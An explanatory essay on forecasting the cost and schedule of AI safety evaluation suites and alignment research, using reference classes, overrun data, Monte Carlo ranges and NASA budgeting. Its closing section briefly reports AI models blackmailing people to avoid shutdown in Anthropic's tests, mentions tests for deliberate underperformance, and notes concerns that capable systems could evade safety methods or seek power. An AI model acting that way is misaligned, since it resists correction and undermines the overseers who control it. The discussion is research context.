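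The example suite already includes assumed values for some of these constants. Staff read one record in ten and spend half an hour on each, so c is 0.05 hours per record. The plan allows 80 staff hours for every task, whatever its length, which amounts to assuming that b is 0. METR's old bounty paid task authors in proportion to task length, which implied that b was 1. The true value of b is probably between 0 and 1.

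Each row of the table uses the value of a × D that gives the planned total of 3,200 hours for the original 40 tasks.

| b | Staff hours for an 8-hour task | Staff hours for an 80-hour task | Staff cost of ten new 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | $80,000 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 130 | $183,000 |
| 1 | 18 | 178 | $356,000 |

All three versions give the same estimate for the existing suite, but the highest estimate for extending it is more than four times the lowest. A team that recorded only its total hours couldn't tell which version was right.

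To fit the formula, a team would need the staff hours for each task, split into specification, writing, scoring, checking and repair. It would also need the task's domain, the date, the tools used, the first guess at the task's length, and the measured time. The first guess matters because it is the only length available when forecasting. The data would also need to include hours spent on abandoned tasks. If these take up a quarter of the total effort, a formula fitted only to finished tasks will give estimates that are 25% too low.

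METR's current suite has 228 tasks, so a single organisation could in principle have plenty of data to estimate a and b. But all the tasks share METR's standards, staff and software, so they would be of little use for predicting what another group would spend. A general formula would need records from many groups, including several in each domain to estimate D. It should also have few constants. Menzies and colleagues warn that small data sets may not contain enough information to fit COCOMO's 24 parameters, in which case the formula could fit noise.

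A team planning its own work can start with much less data. The builders of the example suite could roughly estimate b and a × D from the hours recorded on ten tasks of mixed lengths.

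## How can the record of past projects correct an estimate?

The estimates for the example suite so far come from its own tasks, baselines and lines of code, and add up to about $1.03 million. Another way to estimate is to find out how far off the estimates for similar projects were, then correct this one by a similar amount.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a project's duration and cost even when the planner knows that similar projects have overrun. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later attributed this to an "inside view", in which planners think about the parts of their own project. The "outside view" starts from the results of other people's finished projects of a similar kind.

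Kahneman gives the example of a team of academics and teachers with whom he was writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the remaining time ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate had been as low as everyone else's, how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team finished the curriculum eight years later.

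Some low estimates are deliberate. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) found that costs in several cases seemed to be "aimed at the figure necessary to obtain approval". A group competing for a grant has the same incentive. The outside view corrects low estimates whether or not they are deliberate, because it uses only the size of past errors.

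### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A reference class is a set of finished, similar projects. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, set out the method for British transport planners:

1. Choose a class that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable.
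2. Calculate each project's cost overrun as a percentage of its estimate, and sort the results. This normally takes at least ten projects, with all the estimates made at the same stage of planning.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. Without good evidence to the contrary, it counts as an ordinary member of the class.
4. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and add the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the estimate.

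Among road projects, 20% exceeded their cost estimates by more than 32%. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrun therefore raises a £100 million motorway estimate to £132 million, which is its P80. A planner who accepts a 50% risk adds 15%, which gives a P50 of £115 million.

The planning fallacy can return in the third step, since most managers can think of reasons why their project is safer than average. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) advises adjusting the result only when there is strong evidence that the project really is better or worse than past ones.

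An estimator can also count the same risk twice. The $1.03 million estimate for the example suite leaves out repairs, which might cost $91,200. If the estimates for the past projects in the class also left out repairs, the uplift already covers them, and adding the $91,200 before applying the uplift would make the corrected figure too high.

### How far IT projects overrun

For *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. They asked 367 firms for records, and 29 agreed, including consultancies with data on many clients. Almost half of the projects came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests. The researchers could compare estimated and actual cost for 4,677 projects.

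The median project cost what its owners had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a small group of projects went badly wrong. In 495 of them, about 11%, the cost more than doubled. For these the researchers fitted a power law, in which the probability density of the cost ratio x is proportional to

x^(−2.3), for x above 2.

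Under this formula, a project that has reached twice its estimate has a 2^(−1.3), or 41%, chance of reaching four times. One that has reached four times has the same 41% chance of reaching eight. Projects that reach at least twice their estimates end up costing 8.7 times their estimates on average. If 11% of projects cost that much and the rest cost about what was estimated, the average across all projects is 1.8 times the estimate, so the worst 11% account for nearly all of the average overrun. Beyond ten times the estimate, overruns in the real data are even worse than the formula predicts. One small project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

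Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen when parts of a system depend on each other, so that one fault causes others. They showed in a simulation that such dependence could produce a pattern of extreme overruns, but this doesn't prove that it causes them in real projects. The example suite has this weakness because all 40 tasks run on the same software. If the team found a serious fault in that software late, they might have to repeat the baselines for many tasks.

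The true record is probably worse than these figures. Firms that track their costs and agree to share them may manage projects better than others, and the data exclude cancelled projects.

Earlier surveys found smaller averages. Flyvbjerg and colleagues list five surveys, each covering 32 to 155 projects, whose average cost overruns ranged from 10% to 67%. They also list a comparison of 42 software projects by Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen. Effort overran by an average of 9% on projects that used flexible methods and 29% on those that went through fixed phases in order, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. If 11% of projects are in the extreme group, a survey of 75 will include only about eight of them, and its average will depend heavily on how large their overruns are.

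For the example suite, the median would leave the estimate at $1.03 million and the mean would raise it to $1.85 million. A funder with hundreds of such projects should budget for the mean. A team with one project is more likely than not to spend less than $1.85 million, but it has about an 11% chance of needing more than $2.05 million.

### The UK Treasury's range

An estimator with no data can use the standard uplifts from HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* has a category called "equipment and development", which includes software and leading-edge projects. Its range is 10% to 200% on capital cost and 10% to 54% on duration. For the example suite, that gives:

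| | Estimate | With the lower uplift | With the upper uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.03 million | $1.1 million | $3.1 million |
| Duration | 12 months | 13.2 months | 18.5 months |

The lower duration already looks doubtful, because COCOMO II gave 14.5 months for the software alone.

The upper figure in the table is based on the average overrun of past projects, so some projects did worse and it shouldn't be read as a worst case. The lower figure is a target for a well-managed project by the time it awards its main contract, rather than a best case. HM Treasury tells appraisers to start at the upper figure and reduce it only as they deal with the causes of overruns and independent checks confirm that they have. The estimate for the suite therefore starts at $3.1 million.

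The evidence for this starting point is weak. Mott MacDonald studied 50 public projects, each costing more than £40 million, and found an average cost overrun of 214% for conventionally procured equipment and development. It reported that one project "greatly affected" this average. The study's appendix lists only one such conventionally procured project, a ship lift at the Faslane naval base in Scotland. The only other equipment project listed is a privately financed defence telecommunications service, and the study gives no capital overrun for privately financed equipment projects. The upper uplift for a software project in Britain may therefore come mostly from the ship lift.

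Mott MacDonald says in a footnote that the guidance should not be directly applied to projects with a large element of research. In another, it says that organisations now tend to abandon equipment and development projects when the overrun reaches 150%. The example suite would reach that overrun at about $2.6 million, so an organisation following that pattern would abandon it before it cost $3.1 million.

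The percentages are still in use. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, its manual for appraising public spending, requires an adjustment for optimism. Public bodies should base the adjustment on their own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies, and use the generic percentages only when they have no such evidence. The official page for those percentages, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), shows no update since April 2013.

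HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published in June, still cites the 2013 guidance. Its example is an unusual civil engineering project with an estimate of £100 million and an uplift of 66%, or £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million. This raises the estimate to £110 million but cuts the uplift to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million. The document gives no example for equipment and development.

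### Choosing the class

The choice of reference class can matter more than any other step. For example, a Swiss energy foundation commissioned a forecast for a planned underground radioactive waste store, which had no adequate precedent anywhere. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) mainly considered classifying the store with mines, because it would be a deep hole in the ground, or with nuclear power stations, because it would hold radioactive material.

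The median cost overrun was 0% for mines more than 300 metres deep and 68% for new nuclear power stations. The researchers then examined 22 existing waste stores that were smaller or simpler. In statistical tests, the waste stores' overruns did not differ significantly from those of power stations, but nuclear projects differed clearly from mines. So the researchers put the waste stores and power stations into one class, with uplifts of 67% for P50 and 202% for P80. This raised the P80 cost to about 25 billion Swiss francs, compared with the government's estimate of 12 billion. With only 22 waste stores, the tests could easily have missed a real difference from power stations, but testing for differences is still better than choosing a class because it sounds similar.

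Applying several classes to the example suite's $1.03 million shows how much is at stake:

| Class | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| IT projects | $1.03 million | below $2.05 million |
| British roads | $1.18 million | $1.35 million |
| British rail | $1.44 million | $1.61 million |
| Nuclear projects | $1.71 million | $3.10 million |

Nobody would choose roads or nuclear power as a model for an evaluation. But the candidates that people might seriously propose for AI safety work also differ a great deal from each other:

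| Class | Evaluation suite | Trial with human participants | Research agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fits the supporting software and scoring | Fits little of the work | Fits only the code for experiments |
| Clinical trials | Fits the recruitment of baseliners | Fits most of the work | Fits only studies with participants |
| Weapons development | Fits if the test needs an unproven method | Poor fit | Fits if there is a fixed performance target |
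| Large science projects | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits the building of facilities |

No single class of past projects covers the whole example suite. HM Treasury recommends treating the equipment part of a larger programme as a separate project, and an evaluation team could do the same with its software. Applying the IT mean of 1.8 only to the $562,000 of software gives a total of $1.48 million, compared with $1.85 million if it is applied to the whole suite. The $464,000 for tasks and baselines would still need its own correction. For that, the team might look at how often clinical trials recruit on time, because skilled baseliners, like trial participants, are hard to find and can drop out.

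For a trial with human participants, the estimator must also choose which kind of error to measure. Hong and colleagues' biology trial ran for its planned eight weeks, so it would count as a success in a reference class based on delays, even though overestimated success rates had left it too small. To correct for that error, an estimator would need past trials' predicted and actual success rates, and their budgets would be of little help.

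Weapons programmes resemble a research agenda in that they often promise performance nobody has achieved before, and their final costs can include the cost of solving unexpected technical problems. But a weapon has a specification, which the programme can lower when the work proves too hard. Large science projects are imperfect comparisons for a different reason. The overrun on a telescope measures how hard it was to build, not how long astronomers then needed to discover something. A class of such projects could help estimate the cost of a computing centre for alignment research, but not the cost of answering a research question.

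### The objection that nothing similar exists

Some planners say their project is unique and so has no reference class. This is at least partly true of much AI safety work. For example, tests for whether a model is deliberately underperforming have no finished predecessors whose overruns an estimator could collect.

Advocates of the method answer that the projects can differ as long as the planners' errors are similar. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) discusses forecasters for a rail line who refused to compare it with others because every project is unique. The paper accepts that each line has its own location and design, but argues that rail projects are still statistically similar because they tend to cost too much and attract too few passengers. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls the belief that one's project is a special case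 "uniqueness bias". People who hold this belief don't look for comparable projects, so they have only the inside view to rely on.

Some evidence suggests that believing a project is unique is a warning sign. According to *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT, projects that their own staff describe as unique are three times as likely to have an extreme overrun. The belief may not be the cause, since projects that really are unusual could also be harder. Familiar-looking work can also be risky. In the same data, standard software had a 26% risk of an extreme overrun, compared with 18% for bespoke software.

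The reply works only to the extent that planners cause the overruns. The median overrun is 0% for deep mines and 68% for nuclear power stations. People plan both, so the difference suggests that the work itself matters a great deal. A reference class of ordinary IT projects should therefore correct for a safety team's ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting to budget for repairs or expecting baseliners too soon, but it can't correct for a test that nobody knows how to build. Mott MacDonald makes the same distinction, warning that a project has "no guarantee of delivery" if it depends on developing new technology.

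*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which supports the outside view, concedes that it may fail to predict outcomes beyond all precedent, but expects this to happen in very few cases. Such failures may be more common in AI, where the technology could soon do some of the work itself, a possibility that railway builders have rarely had to consider. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project because commercial models were improving faster than it had expected.

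### Keeping an estimate log

A team's own record avoids most of these problems because its past projects involved the same people and the same kind of work. Before each project starts, the team writes down the estimate, the scope, the date and who made the estimate. When the project ends, the team adds the actual cost and duration. It should also keep the entries for cancelled projects, or the record will have the same gap as the IT data.

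One large project can add many entries to the record. The builders of the example suite could log an estimate for each of the 40 tasks. But these would provide less evidence than entries from 40 separate projects, because one bad month or one fault in the shared software would affect many tasks at once.

The difficulty is that a new team has only a few results, and any of them could be a fluke. It can combine them with a reference class by treating the class as if it were a certain number of extra projects:

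log of corrected ratio = (k × log of class ratio + n × average log of the team's ratios) ÷ (k + n).

Each ratio is actual cost divided by estimated cost, and n is the number of projects the team has finished. Taking logarithms stops one very large ratio from dominating the result. The weight k is how many projects the class counts for. In theory, k is the variance between projects within a team divided by the variance between teams, both measured in logs, so it should be large when teams are similar and projects vary a lot. In practice, the team will have to guess the value of k.

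Suppose the class has a typical ratio of 1.4 and the team sets k at 5 (both figures are illustrative). The team's first three evaluations cost 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times their estimates. The formula lowers the ratio only to 1.23, which would put the example suite at $1.26 million, although the team might conclude from these results that it doesn't need a correction. If a fourth evaluation then costs four times its estimate, the simple average of the team's ratios rises from 1.0 to 1.75, while the formula's ratio returns to 1.40.

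The same caution applies to the five software records that reduced the COCOMO II estimate from $562,000 to $306,000. If the team gave the formula's original constants as much weight as five projects, the estimate would fall only to $415,000.

This method corrects the typical estimate, but a short log contains little information about extreme overruns. If 11% of projects cost more than double their estimates, about a third of teams with ten finished projects will have had no such overrun. Those teams should still use the larger class to estimate the chance of one.

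## How is a range put around an estimate?

An estimator can give each part of a project a range and combine the ranges into one for the total. This helps show which part is most likely to run over, which a reference class doesn't do because it corrects the estimate using other people's projects. NASA combined ranges this way in the 1960s with a method called PERT, using an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic value for every item in a schedule. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), NASA dropped PERT in 1967 after deciding that the gain in accuracy didn't justify the cost. It now requires a more elaborate version for its large projects.

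### From three values to a P80

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the project into parts, and give each a low, a likely and a high value.
2. Choose a distribution for each part, which sets how probable the values in between are. The simplest is triangular: the probability rises in a straight line from the low value to the likely one, then falls in a straight line to the high one.
3. Decide which parts tend to run over together.
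4. Have a program pick a random value for each part and add them up, thousands of times. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation.
5. Sort the totals. Out of 10,000, the 5,000th is the P50 and the 8,000th is the P80.

The example suite has four main parts. The figures are illustrative, in thousands of dollars:

| Part | Low | Likely | High | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 262 | 562 | 1,205 | 676 | 197 |
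| Task work | 240 | 320 | 640 | 400 | 86 |
| Baselines | 104 | 144 | 562 | 270 | 104 |
| Repairs | 0 | 91 | 182 | 91 | 37 |
| Sum | 606 | 1,117 | 2,589 | 1,437 | |

The software range runs from half to twice the planned lines of code. The high value for baselines assumes they cost $100 an hour and half the attempts fail. The high value for repairs assumes 24 broken tasks instead of 12.

The mean of a triangular distribution is (low + likely + high) ÷ 3, and its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

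(low² + likely² + high² − low × likely − low × high − likely × high) ÷ 18.

For a simple sum like this one, an estimator can approximate the simulation by hand. The means add up to $1.44 million. If the parts are independent, their variances also add up, which gives a standard deviation of $241,000. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the P50 is the mean and the P80 is 0.84 standard deviations above it, at $1.64 million. The likely values add up to less than the mean, $1.12 million, because three of the four parts can run over by much more than they can run under.

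### Parts that run over together

Independence means that an overrun in one part makes an overrun in another no more likely. If n parts each have standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation r, then

variance of the total = n × s² + n × (n − 1) × r × s².

Suppose an estimate has ten parts, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The total has a mean of 10 whatever the correlation between the parts. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 1.6 and a P80 of 11.3. If their correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 3.7 and the P80 is 13.1. The range is wider because correlated overruns and savings cancel out less than independent ones. An estimator who wrongly assumed independence here would hold a reserve of 1.3 above the mean instead of 3.1.

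For the example suite, a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation to $345,000 and the P80 to $1.73 million. The original estimate of $1.03 million has about a 12% chance of being enough.

The correlation between parts is usually a guess, so it helps to name the causes they share. A developer might release its model late or withdraw the team's access to it. The threat model might change, so the tasks, their baselines and some of the software no longer test the right thing. The estimator can add each event to the simulation with a probability, a cost and a delay. If three staff had to wait for a model with nothing else to do, each month would cost $45,600, at 152 hours per person and $100 an hour. The NASA Office of Inspector General notes that managers can also run the simulation with and without a risk to see whether preventing it is worth the money.

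Teams easily leave out causes of delay and higher cost that they don't control. NASA planned to launch its OCO-2 satellite on a Taurus XL, the type of rocket that had failed to put the satellite's predecessor into orbit, but the team's first simulation included no risk from the rocket. When another Taurus XL failed in 2011, OCO-2 had to switch rockets. The planned launch slipped by two years and the life-cycle cost rose from $350 million to $468 million. An evaluation team depends on a developer's model much as the OCO-2 team depended on its rocket.

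### Why parallel work runs late

Durations need different arithmetic when tasks run in parallel, because the next step has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose a first round of testing needs the software, the tasks, the baselines, access to the model and rented computers. If these are independent and each has an even chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an 80% chance overall, each would need about a 96% chance.

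A plan can be too short even if the average for every task is right. If five independent tasks run in parallel, and each task's duration is normally distributed with a mean of ten weeks and a standard deviation of two weeks, the slowest will take 12.3 weeks on average.

Correlation between tasks raises the chance that everything is ready together, from 3% to 17% at a correlation of 0.5. It also makes several tasks late at once when things go badly, so the team can't easily move staff from one to another.

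NASA had trouble with parallel work in its Space Network Ground Segment Sustainment project. Few of the schedulers had experience with software projects that had several development and integration activities under way at once. The managers had listed the right risks, including this one, but badly underestimated some of them. These underestimates contributed to a cost overrun of $346 million and a delay of 27 months.

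### How wide the ranges should be

Early estimates of a program's size can be wrong by a factor of four, so the example suite could need from 2,500 to 40,000 lines of code. The COCOMO II cost estimate for that range runs from $122,000 to $2.6 million, which is much wider than the range in the table.

The evidence for the factor of four is thin. The USC Center for Software Engineering's COCOMO II manual plots seven programs that different teams built from the same vague specification, and five later proposals to the US Air Force. The original figure came from Boehm's 1981 book. The book chapter *The Cone of Uncertainty* quotes a footnote in which Boehm says the ranges were "determined subjectively" and meant as 80% limits.

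People usually draw this uncertainty as a cone that narrows as a project proceeds. Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, used data from the software company Landmark Graphics to question whether the cone narrows. The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) describes this dataset as the only public one on how software projects revise their schedules. It covers 882 estimates for 121 projects, or about seven per project, but includes no cancelled projects.

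According to *Cone of Uncertainty*, Steve McConnell, who popularised the cone of uncertainty, argues that it narrows only if a team actively reduces uncertainty by making decisions and checking work. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a page from his company, Construx, also says that the cone shows the errors of skilled estimators, so less skilled ones may do worse.

People may disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Suppose a team's estimate of its remaining work can always be wrong by a factor of two. With 12 months left, the range is 6 to 24 months, and with 2 months left, it is 1 to 4 months. The range for the finishing date has narrowed from 18 months to 3, but the team is no better at estimating. The builders of the example suite could improve their estimates by making one 80-hour task early, since short tasks are a poor guide to long ones.

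Experts' own ranges tend to be too narrow. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken found that such ranges for 195 activities in student software projects contained the actual effort only 62% of the time. In another experiment, software professionals estimated 30 tasks and learned the result after each one. Feedback helped, but their 90% ranges remained too narrow, containing 64% of the outcomes for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten.

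One reason ranges are too narrow is that people tend to ignore the confidence level that goes with them, as Jørgensen found among software professionals in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*. Their managers may also reward narrow ranges. Overcoming Bias' *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers* describes an experiment in which 37 software professionals imagined managing two developers, both instructed to be 90% confident in their ranges. The participants tended to prefer the overconfident developer.

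Under a normal approximation, a "90%" range that contains only 64% of outcomes would have to be 1.8 times as wide to contain 90%. If the ranges for the example suite are equally overconfident, correcting them gives a standard deviation of $621,000 and raises the P80 from $1.73 million to $1.96 million.

A team with records can use its past errors instead of asking for opinions. If the next project is of the same kind as n past ones, the chance that its ratio of actual to estimated cost falls between the lowest and highest past ratios is

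(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1).

The suite's builders have completed five software projects, each of which took between 40% and 80% of COCOMO II's estimate. There is a 67% chance that the next one will fall in that range. They would need 19 past projects to get a 90% range this way.

### Contingency and who holds it

The example suite has an estimate of $1.03 million and a P80 of $1.73 million, so its contingency is $0.70 million. HM Treasury instead calculates contingency by adding the remaining optimism uplift to the value of any identified risks that the planners haven't prevented.

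The second part of that sum works badly for a single project with one large risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a change of threat model will force the team to replace half of its tasks and baselines, at a cost of $232,000. The expected cost is 20% of that, or $46,400. A reserve of that size would cover only a fifth of the work if the change happened, and would go unused otherwise. A funder with ten such projects could expect to need about $464,000 in total, so the combined reserve would be useful.

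A project manager who controls a reserve can act on a problem quickly, but may also spend the money on improvements because it is there. NASA therefore splits its reserves. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the project manager controls the reserves set out in the project's agreement with the agency, and headquarters may hold more to release if the project needs more money or time. Splitting the example suite's budget the same way would give the team its P50 of $1.44 million and leave $290,000 with the funder.

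### NASA's joint budgets

Since 2009 NASA has set these amounts with a joint confidence level, which NASA (2012) defines as the probability that a project will meet both its cost target and its completion date. NASA normally budgets projects at the 70% level and funds them at the 50% level. A lower budget level needs a documented justification, according to GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration's Schedule Management Handbook*.

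The team starts with a schedule of all the remaining work and attaches costs to each task. Some costs, such as materials, stay the same if the task is late, while others, such as salaries, grow with every extra week. The team then adds ranges, specific risks and correlations. Each simulation run produces both a cost and a finish date, because a delay also raises the cost. Many combinations of budget and date have a 70% chance of being met, so managers can accept a later date in return for a smaller budget.

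By August 2015, ten projects with such an analysis had launched, and only two had exceeded their budgets by more than 10%. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 large projects went over budget, with average cost growth of 53%. But NASA had already revised the budgets of three of the ten. The Mars Science Laboratory finished 3% over its revised budget and 83% over its 2006 budget.

The ten projects are also too few to show whether the percentages were accurate. If each budget had at least a 70% chance of being enough, about seven or more of the ten projects should have stayed within budget, but only five did. A result that low would still happen by chance about 15% of the time.

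Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA’s JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions under the rule with 25 earlier or exempt ones. Prince, who managed a NASA cost office, measured growth from each project's own estimate at its preliminary design review:

| Average growth | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Design and development cost | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| Development schedule | 29.1% | 27.7% |

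None of the differences was statistically significant. Prince explains that other NASA data look better partly because they measure growth from the agency's official commitment. For one group of 15 missions, costs grew by an average of 26.0% from the project's estimate and 11.6% from the commitment, which includes the reserves. So the rule doesn't seem to have made project teams better at estimating, but the reserves covered part of their errors, which may satisfy a funder who wants to avoid surprises.

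The quality of the inputs limits the method. The NASA Office of Inspector General examined nine projects closely and found significant weaknesses in five. On one lunar mission, team members were too confident about their own parts and reported too few risks. An outside estimate that added risks from earlier missions raised the commitment by $27 million and eight months. Several projects chose a confidence level to match the figure they already had. The software kept no record of changes to the inputs, so reviewers couldn't see whether a team had adjusted them until the answer looked reasonable. A small evaluation team could avoid that problem by recording its ranges in its estimate log before running the simulation.

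### Long tails and portfolios

The normal approximation fails when a few projects have extreme overruns. In the ten-part example with a correlation of 0.5, it puts the chance of the total costing more than double its mean at about 1 in 290. About 1 in 9 of the IT projects in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data cost more than double their estimates. The power law they fitted to those projects has infinite variance, so there is no finite standard deviation to put into the formulas above. Triangular distributions are no better, because they give zero probability to anything above the high value. A simulation can use a distribution with a longer upper tail, such as a lognormal, but someone still has to choose how long the tail is.

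A forecast for many projects is safer than one for a single project because some overruns and savings cancel out. Suppose a funder pays for ten projects like the example suite, each with a mean of $1.44 million and a standard deviation of $345,000. The reserve above the mean that gives an 80% chance of covering them all is:

| What the funder pays for | Reserve per project |
|---|---|
| One project | $290,000 |
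| Ten independent projects | $92,000 |
| Ten projects with a correlation of 0.5 | $215,000 |

The third row may be closer to the truth for safety evaluations, because ten teams waiting for the same model will all be late if the model is late. NASA's Artemis programme to return astronauts to the moon has the same problem. GAO's *NASA* (2025) warns that the newer Artemis projects depend on each other, so a delay in one can delay them all.

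Long tails also limit how much a portfolio reduces uncertainty. With a normal distribution, the average of 100 independent projects is ten times less uncertain than a single project. With the power law for IT projects, it is only about three times less uncertain, because one disaster can outweigh many small savings. Of the 53 major NASA projects that GAO examined in 2025, 30 kept their development costs less than 15% over budget, but three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of all the overruns. In July 2026, one of the three, the Orion crew capsule, which had gone through a joint cost and schedule analysis in 2015, accounted for about $3.5 billion of the $4.7 billion in cumulative overruns on NASA's current projects.

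Orion also shows why a large project can't rely on the rest of a portfolio. The NASA Office of Inspector General doubts that the usual 70% level suits single-project programmes, which can't draw on savings from sister projects. An evaluation group with a single grant is in the same position. It can budget at a higher percentile, and it can also ask the funder to hold a reserve for several groups, with rules agreed in advance for when each may draw on it.

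## Can the cost of alignment research be forecast when nobody knows how hard it is?

The high estimate for the example suite, $2.6 million, is about four times the low one. For alignment research, the past projects that researchers use as comparisons differ in size by a factor of more than 100, and some researchers doubt that any amount of work would be enough. Given this uncertainty, nobody can produce a useful P80 for solving alignment. A funder can still forecast the cost of the next stage of research and estimate how much the odds of success would improve with more work.

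### How hard researchers think alignment is

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a diagram of views on how hard alignment will be, with the labels trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

The labels have no units. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the work behind each comparison:

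| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| P versus NP, in total | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, 2001 to early 2026 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The essay's figures are rough and came largely from asking AI models. The gap between steam engines and Apollo is also partly due to the steam-engine figure covering only safety work, while the Apollo figure covers all of rocketry. P versus NP may need no more work than steam-engine safety did, but it is further along Olah's scale because it seems to need a new idea, and few people are qualified to look for one.

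The essay ranks alignment as harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo. Sometime between 1945 and 1954, as much work had gone into rocketry as has now gone into alignment. The best rockets then flew about 200 miles and crashed, and the author thinks alignment is further along than that. The author guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done. If that work took 10,000 person-years, 40,000 to 90,000 remain. At the Institute for Progress's allowance of about $350,000 a year for a technical post in government, the remaining work would cost $14 billion to $32 billion. Using the whole range of estimates for past work widens this to between $5 billion and $85 billion.

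Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives a more divided answer. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he places alignment in the trivial or steam-engine range. But he thinks Apollo remains possible and is only "somewhat skeptical" of P versus NP. His main reason is that researchers can still read what today's models do and see when it is wrong, but will lose that check once systems do things too complex for people to follow. He worries most about training systems to pursue long-term goals in the world, which could reward seeking power and which developers had hardly begun to do when he wrote.

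Jan Leike, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team for Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that simple changes to training worked very well. One kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, fell to almost zero in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He agrees with Hubinger that aligning systems beyond human understanding is unsolved. But he thinks people have only the much smaller job of building a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest.

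People who compare alignment to P versus NP think that most work so far has brought a solution no closer. They argue that methods which work on today's models may fail on a system clever enough to evade them, and that people may be unable to invent replacements. Researchers would also have to succeed before such a system existed, because they would probably lose a contest with it afterwards. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes this view but disagrees, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions. The author admits that some vital layer might still need a discovery.

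For a cost forecast, the main disagreement is over whether work on today's models counts towards the total work alignment needs. If it does, 10,000 person-years of it may be a tenth of the job, rather than the almost none it may be if the hard part lies entirely ahead. A poll of AI experts wouldn't settle this, since only 47% of the 111 surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

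*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) argues that even if alignment is relatively easy, humanity would probably still fail unless governments and developers took the danger more seriously. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. On both views, the outcome depends heavily on how much work people fund.

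### What each doubling of effort buys

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about such problems. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D. Nobody has a solution until the total effort reaches D, and then the problem is completely solved. Since nobody knows D, he spreads it evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, then

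chance of success by effort z = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x).

Suppose solving an alignment problem takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years (an illustrative range), with each order of magnitude equally likely. Each doubling of effort within that range then adds log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 therefore raises the chance as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, with a thousandth of the extra work.

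The P50 is the square root of 10 × 100,000, which is 1,000. The mean is (y − x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Budget | Researcher-years | Cost at $350,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1,000 | $350 million |
| Mean | 10,900 | $3.8 billion |
| P80 | 15,800 | $5.5 billion |

Ordinary contingency is almost useless here. Adding 20% to the P50 budget raises the chance of success from 50% to only 52%, and a funder who wants an 80% chance needs almost 16 times the P50 budget. It therefore makes more sense to choose a sum and estimate the chance of success at that level of funding.

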